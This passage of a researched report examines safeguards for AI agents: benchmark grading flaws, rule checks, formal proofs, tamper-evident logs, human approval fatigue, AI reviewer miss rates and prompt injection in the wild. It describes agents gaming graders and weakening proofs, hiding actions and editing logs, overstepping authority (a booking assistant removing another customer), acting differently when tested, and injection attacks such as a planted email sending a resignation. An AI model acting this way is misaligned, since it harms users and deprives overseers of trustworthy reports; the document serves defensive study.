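τ-bench was one of them. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that GPT-4o passed by trying. In the shop tasks, doing nothing is enough for only 6%. Doing nothing is at least harmless, but it isn't evidence that an agent understood the rules.

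Other benchmarks had flaws that could make scores too high or too low. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, without doing any of them, because it had access to the tests that graded it. KernelBench tested programs on too narrow a range of inputs, which raised the apparent success rate by 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, websites used in 13 of the 46 browser tasks had changed since its release, and the grader rejected work that should have counted, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

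Zhu and colleagues recommend three precautions for tests that compare final states. The answer key should include every state a correct solution could produce. The comparison should also cover parts of the system that the task shouldn't affect. Finally, the correct state should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by chance or with a trivial change. For example, a refund test could accept either a card refund or store credit if the customer agreed to both, check that other orders haven't changed, and require a correct explanation when the right decision is to refuse.

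Newer benchmarks have begun to report how well they meet the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that withholds the final test data from the agent, has a separate agent score the work with a standard program, and uses a third agent to look for attempts to game the score. The paper also notes that the benchmark has no human results for comparison.

### Rules that run before the action

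A rule check can stop a refund before it is issued, whereas a check on the final state runs too late. The rule check runs either before the harness passes the agent's call to the tool or inside the tool itself.

τ-bench has both rules that code enforces and rules that the agent has only read. Its exchange tool returns an error if the order doesn't exist, hasn't arrived or doesn't contain the item, so the agent can't break those rules through that tool. The airline's baggage allowance appears only in the rules document. The agent works out how many bags the passenger must pay for, and it can enter the wrong number.

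The simplest check for the refund limit is one line of code requiring the amount to be no more than $100. But that would let the agent refund $80 twice on the same order. A better check adds the order's earlier refunds to the new one, so it needs the shop's records as well as the tool call.

Those records are also a better source of facts than the conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's mistakes. A refund check can similarly take the price and the card from the order record, which the customer can't change by writing to the agent. The shop also has to apply the check to every tool that can give customers money or credit. If the agent can issue store credit through another tool, a limit on the refund tool doesn't limit the shop's losses.

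Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy, so they prefer deterministic checks to using a model to check an agent's actions.

Strict rules can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, as FIDES's policies did on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A refund limit should cause much less trouble, because the shop can write it once and apply it to every conversation.

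A personal assistant's permissions should change with each request. One option is to clear the agent's memory of the conversation and work out new permissions from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues propose developing policy languages simple enough for software to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's overall permissions. The shop could also use such a language to check whether a new rule about store credit opens a way around the refund limit.

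### What a proof covers

A rule check tests one action at a time, and a software test tries a limited number of inputs. A formal proof can cover every input within stated limits. A person or a model writes the property to be proved and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows.

Formal verification used to be slow work for specialists. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and proving that it matches its specification took years. With AI, proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

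The starting point was fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the project turned these tests into proofs:

1. The researchers took 239 existing fuzz tests and restated the expected result of each as a property of the compiled program.
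2. The property was that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB.
3. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

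The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. It covers only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests run. Because the properties are proved for the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking. Keles wants people to state which properties they proved of which program, and what they had to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified".

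If the shop used one of these libraries to read photos of broken lamps, the proof could rule out a crash caused by a malformed file, but not a refund to the wrong customer. A program can make that mistake while running normally. It is a logic bug, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

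Proofs can cover this kind of behaviour if someone writes down what the right behaviour is. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard. The shop could likewise prove that its software never refunds more than $100 in total on one order. If an agent writes its plan as a program, as CaMeL does, software can analyse the plan before the agent acts and confirm, for example, that it contains only one refund.

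However, these proofs don't show that the action is what the customer wanted. Suppose the customer has two recent lamp orders and the agent refunds the wrong one. The refund is within the limit and goes to the right card, so every proof still holds. Only the customer's message indicated which order they meant, and it was ambiguous, so no property of the program can settle the question.

### Proofs of too little

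A program can pass formal verification with almost nothing proved about whether it does its job. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. For those programs, the verifier had checked, for example, that they would eventually stop, but not that their answers would be right.

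Only 1.9% had a postcondition tied to a separately written specification. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the measure looks only for a reference to that specification and so misses useful postconditions written directly into the program. It also accepts useless postconditions that contain the right name. The method's instructions didn't ask for postconditions, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage, not the method.

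They then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In one of their illustrations of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies that specification. A refund specification that required only a positive amount would be just as easy to satisfy.

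*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a related problem, in which the mathematical model doesn't match the real program. When researchers asked Claude to model a particular piece of software, it produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the software. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard this is, but the figures come from a separate benchmark team. As an easy but partial check, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

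### A record the agent can't rewrite

Some bad refunds will get past every earlier check, and the shop then needs to find out what happened. It can't rely on a record that the agent can edit, as AISI's incident showed.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old refund in a shop's log from $500 to $50, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An agent that controlled the whole log could recompute the hashes, so the shop should also keep copies of recent ones on a system the agent can't reach.

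The log can reveal patterns that a check on one action would miss, such as 40 refunds of $99 to the same card. But the hashes show only that the entries haven't changed, not that they were true when the agent wrote them or that every refund was logged. Comparing the log with the payment company's records can catch both problems.

Whoever reads the log also has to know what an entry proves. An entry for a refund request, for example, doesn't prove that any money was refunded. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in websites, counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had not run. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the results by 32.5%.

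### Someone has to state the rule

The shop's rule was that the agent may "refund orders up to $100". So far this has meant refunds of up to $100, but it could equally mean refunds on orders worth up to $100, in which case the agent should not have refunded anything on the $160 order. The rule also doesn't specify whether delivery costs count, whether several refunds on one order count together toward the limit, or whether exactly $100 is allowed.

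Even the last of these is easy to get wrong. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written programs with proofs, gives an example in which a model wrote "less than" where the task needed "less than or equal to", which excluded a valid case. In the shop, the same mistake would block every refund of exactly $100. If the same misreading goes into the test's answer key, the rule check, the proof and the audit, all four will be consistent with each other but wrong.

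The shop can test the rule before relying on it. Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing a specification on some results it should accept and some it should reject. The people responsible for refunds could decide about two dozen cases by hand, including a refund of exactly $100, a second refund on the same order and a broken item from an expensive order. Engineers could then check whether the written rule gives the same answers. This finds only the misunderstandings that somebody thought to test for, but it requires no knowledge of formal logic.

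Models can help draft rules, but an agent shouldn't write the rule used to check it. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. They also cite research in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

Some instructions can't be made precise. For example, a shop might want its agent to offer a goodwill refund to a customer the shop has treated badly. Software can enforce the refund limit, check the card and record the payment, but a person or another model has to judge whether the customer was treated badly enough to deserve the refund. This fits Keles's argument that correctness gets harder to define the closer software is to its users.

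## How much do human approval and automatic reviewers catch?

When no written rule settles whether an action is acceptable, the user usually has to judge it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would reject harmful actions when they counted the approvals an agent needs, but several studies from 2026 suggest that users often approve them. Some developers now give the decision to a second AI model. In one large test, this caught far more harmful actions than users did, though the second model also misses some kinds.

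### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve. Users' attempts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

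As people gain experience, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises usage research in which new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users step in when something goes wrong, but even they leave the agent alone in more than 90% of its steps.

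Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt Claude only slightly more often. These check-ins are useful, but they depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure, so an agent that is confident in a wrong assumption won't ask.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%).

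Many approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run an installation script can look routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

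### Can people spot a harmful action?

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

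The testers' own projects were not at risk, so developers might be more careful in real work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

People did better in a study by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked in one of three ways:

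| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows routine actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules allow, block or ask | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second row referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, so a person approved every one that went ahead. Standing rules did worst because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

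These participants probably caught more than Anthropic's testers because the descriptions were plain, the session was short and a high share of the actions were suspicious. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, most participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted that call.

Checking an agent's finished work is difficult too. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people program with an agent that sometimes introduced a bug the available tests didn't catch. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such bugs, and in 34 of the 43 failures they were highly confident that the program was right. A clearer display may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned record of the agent's work, but their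 accuracy hardly changed and they were more confident when they missed an error.

### Asking less often

Users see fewer permission prompts if they can approve a whole plan in advance. Claude Code's Plan Mode shows the user what the agent intends to do and lets them edit the plan before the agent acts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently pay more attention to plans. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many harmful plans people catch. A plan also can't list actions that the agent decides on later.

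Another option is for the agent to ask for approval only before irreversible or sensitive steps. Developers seem to want this, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Yan's comparison is the closest evidence on whether it works. Filtering out routine actions cut approval prompts by 44% and lowered the blocking rate only slightly, but the filter relied on a model's judgement rather than a rule about irreversible actions.

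An agent doesn't need approval for actions that can't affect anything outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex carried out 9,280 inside its sandbox, and the other 720 needed approval. That is still too many for one person to examine properly, so OpenAI sends them to an AI reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. After the rejections, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

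### Models that allow or block actions

Claude Code's auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. The harness immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
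2. A fast classifier checks everything else. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the classifier flags the action, a slower check reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the slower check blocks the action too, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what the tools returned. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps injected text away from the reviewer. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer sees tool outputs but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Other monitors read that reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

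A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless action that it blocks, and a miss is a dangerous action that it allows:

- False-positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions
- Miss rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions

| Reviewer | Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Claude Code, March | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
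| Claude Code, August | Commands from the study of paid testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex, April | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |

The 17% comes from the most realistic test but also the smallest. It covered only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

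Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. On its own, the fast classifier missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the study of paid testers, but users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work.

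### How small miss rates add up

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 actions a week to a reviewer with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-positive rate, and 50 of those actions go beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer stops about 41 and lets eight or nine through. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,950 harmless actions, so roughly half of its blocks are mistakes. That is tolerable because a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once, whereas a missed action might delete a production database.

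A lower miss rate helps, but 50 risky actions a week give the reviewer many chances to fail, just as repeated attempts give an attacker many chances to succeed. If the misses are independent, the same formula gives these results:

| Miss rate | Expected misses per week | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 7% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |

Even with a reviewer miss rate of 0.1%, the company should expect two or three misses a year. Halving the number of risky actions the agents attempt would prevent as many misses as halving the reviewer's miss rate.

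### When nobody has stated the limits

Miss rates can be much higher when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

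Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False positives, original request | False positives, limits stated |
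|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original miss rates differ slightly from those in the live runs because the reviewers don't always give the same verdict twice. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a busy user's instructions may be incomplete or wrong. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When they repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

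Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the slower check, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134.

### Which decisions to leave to a person

The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts that users ignore or click through may create an "illusion of oversight". A company might count each click as a safety check and leave out other protections, even though the user would approve almost anything.

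The Forum still favours confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Mistakes in these actions do the most damage, and the actions should be rare enough for someone to examine properly. The user may also know something the reviewer doesn't, such as who owns the files. The companies that built the reviewers also advise against relying on them completely. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex's reviewer does not guarantee security, since testers misled it into approving commands.

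These prompts should describe the action's effect, such as which files it will delete and who owns them. The harness should take those details from the tool call itself, because a compromised agent may hide its actions from the user. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, which suggests that having something concrete to check may help. Making prompts rare is unlikely to be enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

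## Should these three come first?

Human approval can't be the main safeguard on an agent, because people approve too many harmful actions. The case for putting injection resistance, sandboxing and verification first is that they work whatever the model's goals are, that developers can test them before release, and that they limit the damage when something else fails.

Sandboxes and coded checks fit this description well. Injection resistance fits it less well, because it doesn't help when an agent oversteps on its own, without an attacker. The argument for putting it first depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much harm they could do.

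### Who supports this order

Mallah (2026) makes part of this case in *NIST RFI Response*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Mallah wants fixed controls outside the model to come before supervision by a second model, because a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". Mallah also asks for strict network limits, a sandbox around each tool and tamper-evident logs. But the priorities Mallah recommends to NIST and CAISI are, in order, reliable shutdown and containment, ways to undo an agent's actions, and identity checks between agents. Sandboxing falls under containment, but injection resistance isn't on the list.

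*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a roadmap from a workshop of industry and academic researchers, also supports parts of the case. It calls for thorough evaluation before release, separation of data from instructions, and tamper-proof logs, as well as agent identity and recovery after an attack. It reports that the lack of a standard testing environment came up repeatedly at the workshop because it prevents side-by-side comparisons.

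OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of security risks, comes closest to putting prompt injection first, ranking it number one on its list for language-model applications. OWASP (2025) launched a separate list for agents in December, which begins with "agent goal hijack", in which malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the agent list also includes compromised components (4), unexpected code execution (5), poisoned memory (6) and insecure communication between agents (7). Sandboxing is the obvious answer to unexpected code execution.

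Government agencies give more prominence to permissions. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, in that order. The US cybersecurity agency's announcement (CISA, 2026) lists privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps as examples of the new risks. NIST has asked for views on agent security but doesn't appear to have published its own ranking.

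These lists reflect expert judgement about what could go wrong, and their order does not necessarily show how often each problem occurs. The best public evidence on frequency comes from searches of the web.

### Injections on the public web

Google published one such search in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. They then used Gemini to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most raw matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it.

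Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, requests to keep AI agents away, or guidance on how to summarise a page. A few tried to steal data or delete files, and these were mostly crude. Google found little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

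Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which index internet-facing servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections. Some had more than one aim:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
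| Protect personal or copyrighted material from AI | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators had added 81% of the injections in the web archive to their own sites. Only 1.8% came from people posting comments or messages, the kind of attacker that WASP and StakeBench simulate. Injections were also rarer on the most popular sites, so an agent doing an ordinary task probably encounters them even less often than the page count suggests. Job listings and shopping sites were among the exceptions.

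Both searches look for stock phrases, so they can miss attacks that resemble social engineering and don't use those phrases. They also miss email, private documents and most social media. An attacker who wants one company's files would be more likely to send an email than edit a public page. The counts therefore give a minimum for crude injections on the open web but very little information about targeted attacks.

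There are some signs of more organised activity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Shared templates are weak evidence by themselves, because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including the pranks and the defensive ones. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents, which shows that they are interested but not that the tools work.

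### Attempts that worked

A web archive records the planted text but not what an agent did after reading it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). Closed models such as GPT did so in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%). Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs, and in 8% when given the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which parts are hidden.

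These rates come from models that had no tools and were only writing summaries, so they don't measure how often a full agent would take a harmful action. Some runs also failed because the page was too long for the model, which lowers the rate but isn't evidence of resistance. Attempts at data theft were so rare that the 100 samples probably included few or none.

OpenAI has data on attacks against ChatGPT, and wrote in March 2026 that they most often try to send private information from a conversation to a third party. It said that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. If the model is persuaded, a separate check either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI published no numbers. It also described an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked half the time in testing, so not every known attack was weak.

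None of this measures how many people have lost money or data. OWASP wrote in its launch announcement that hidden prompts turned AI assistants into "silent exfiltration engines", but that phrase could describe a flaw that researchers demonstrated as well as one that criminals exploited. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed because agents can hide what they have done, as they did in the Gray Swan contests. Mallah says companies have reasons not to disclose incidents voluntarily, and argues for mandatory reporting. So the lack of good data on victims is not evidence that there are few.

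The field evidence therefore doesn't show that injection is already the most common way agents cause harm. The case for working on it now is that agents are gaining access to more accounts and attacks are getting cheaper. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication for these reasons.

### Harm without an attacker

Some of the best-documented harm of 2026 involved no prompt injection. Examples include the attack on Hugging Face and the Claude incidents, which Anthropic no longer considers purely operational failures.

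GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a smaller case from ordinary use. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had wanted a class but hadn't explicitly approved these methods.

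A model with perfect resistance to injection could have done the same. Sandboxing the assistant would not have helped much either, because it needed access to the booking system to do its job. The better protection was a rule in the booking system that no customer's software may change another customer's place.

Better alignment would reduce the number of such actions that agents attempt, so it is worth working on alongside containment. But alignment is harder to test before release, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Mallah also describes an agent that slowly gathers data and credentials. A check on individual actions would miss this because each step is permitted. Mallah wants evaluators to watch agents covertly over long periods in realistic conditions, which requires far more resources than running a benchmark.

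### Permissions, memory and tools

Permissions are perhaps the strongest candidate for a fourth priority. Many agents hold passwords or access tokens that cover whole accounts and stay valid indefinitely. Anyone who takes over such an agent effectively controls all of those accounts. Mallah recommends permissions that cover only named actions, expire by default and can't be passed on by the agent. The user should also be able to revoke them all in one place.

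David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an agent is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. The email assistant would then be unable to forward private mail while reading a stranger's message. The rule helps only if the harness enforces it, and it would interrupt a lot of useful work, as the strict policies in CaMeL and FIDES do.

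Permissions overlap with sandboxing and verification, since all of them restrict what an agent can do. But a team whose priorities include sandboxing but not permissions could easily put an agent in an excellent virtual machine and still give it a token for the company's entire file store.

A safeguard that allows too much can also help attackers. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for a security company. In some attacks Fogel described, lists of approved commands made the attacker's job easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel recommends short-lived credentials and monitoring that can stop an agent as fast as it acts.

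Poisoned memory is a different problem. If an agent saves an attacker's text in its notes, it may lose track of the source and read the text weeks later as its own. A benchmark that resets the agent after each task can't detect this, so a low attack success rate within one session doesn't rule it out.

Tools can also change after a developer has tested them. Mallah points to this risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, where a malicious server can change its behaviour after an agent has registered it. Testing before release is one of the main attractions of the three safeguards, but it would cover only the harmless version of such a server. Mallah, like Nichols and colleagues, therefore wants a bill of materials for agents, which lists every component with details such as its origin and version. A company could use it to find which of its agents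 use a compromised tool, but only after someone had discovered the compromise.

### When many agents interact

Mallah's strongest objection to per-agent safeguards is that agents that are harmless individually can cause harm as a group. Mallah's example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents created a "religion", hired people outside normal channels and produced malware, though no designer intended this. Mallah argues that monitoring each agent separately, however thoroughly, can't detect such behaviour because the pattern exists only across the group.

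A related danger is that many agents run on the same model and may fail together. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised by a certain message. If their failures are independent, the company should expect about 100 compromised agents. If they all respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none is compromised and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. The average is the same, but in the second case a successful attack compromises about a hundred times as many agents. Real agents are somewhere in between, and testing them one at a time doesn't show how correlated their failures are.

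This is a serious gap, but Mallah acknowledges that nobody has a validated method for predicting or detecting such group behaviour. Developers therefore can't yet require agents to pass a test for it, though they can already require separate sandboxes. Separate sandboxes would have helped in the Hugging Face incident, but they are less useful for agents whose job is to work with others. For those agents, research on group behaviour seems at least as urgent as another injection benchmark.

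### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. In March, OpenAI was more hopeful about better models. It expected a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but added that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

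David C doubts that a complete fix is possible, because language models don't separate instructions from data. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. David C also fears a repeat of SQL injection. Developers had built that flaw into many websites before they dealt with the risk, so it took about a decade of breaches to become rare.

Attack success rates reported since then have been low. For example, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. These results don't contradict David C, because a test can't rule out attacks that nobody tried. But they are evidence against the more pessimistic view that training and classifiers would never achieve much, since resistance has improved a great deal without a new architecture.

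Whether a low rate is good enough depends partly on the attacker's costs. As an invented example, suppose each message costs a tenth of a cent to send and a successful theft brings in $50. Leaving aside the cost of developing the attack, it pays as long as more than one message in 50,000 works:

break-even success rate = cost per attempt ÷ gain per success = $0.001 ÷ $50 = 0.002%

A success rate of 0.1% would be excellent on today's benchmarks, but the attacker would still make a large profit. If limits on the agent reduce the average gain to 50 cents, the break-even success rate rises to 0.2% and the same attack loses money. Resistance lowers the success rate and containment lowers the gain, so each makes the other more effective against criminals who want money. An attacker who wants one particular person's secrets might attack even at a loss.

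### Where each view puts the effort

If OpenAI's December view is right, developers should keep finding new attacks before criminals do. OpenAI does this with an attacker model, which can test each attack in a simulator and revise it before the real attempt. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar method, in which software generates variants of known attacks from a catalogue to train and test defences.

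Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Google's variants could have the same problem. Google holds some of them back for testing, but if the training and test sets derive from the same few attacks, a good test result is weak evidence that an agent can resist a new kind. Making the attacks more varied is probably more useful than adding to their number.

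David C's view favours putting most effort into fixed limits on what the agent can do, as in CaMeL. It also implies that organisations should be ready to leave some tasks to people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly recommends that organisations introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

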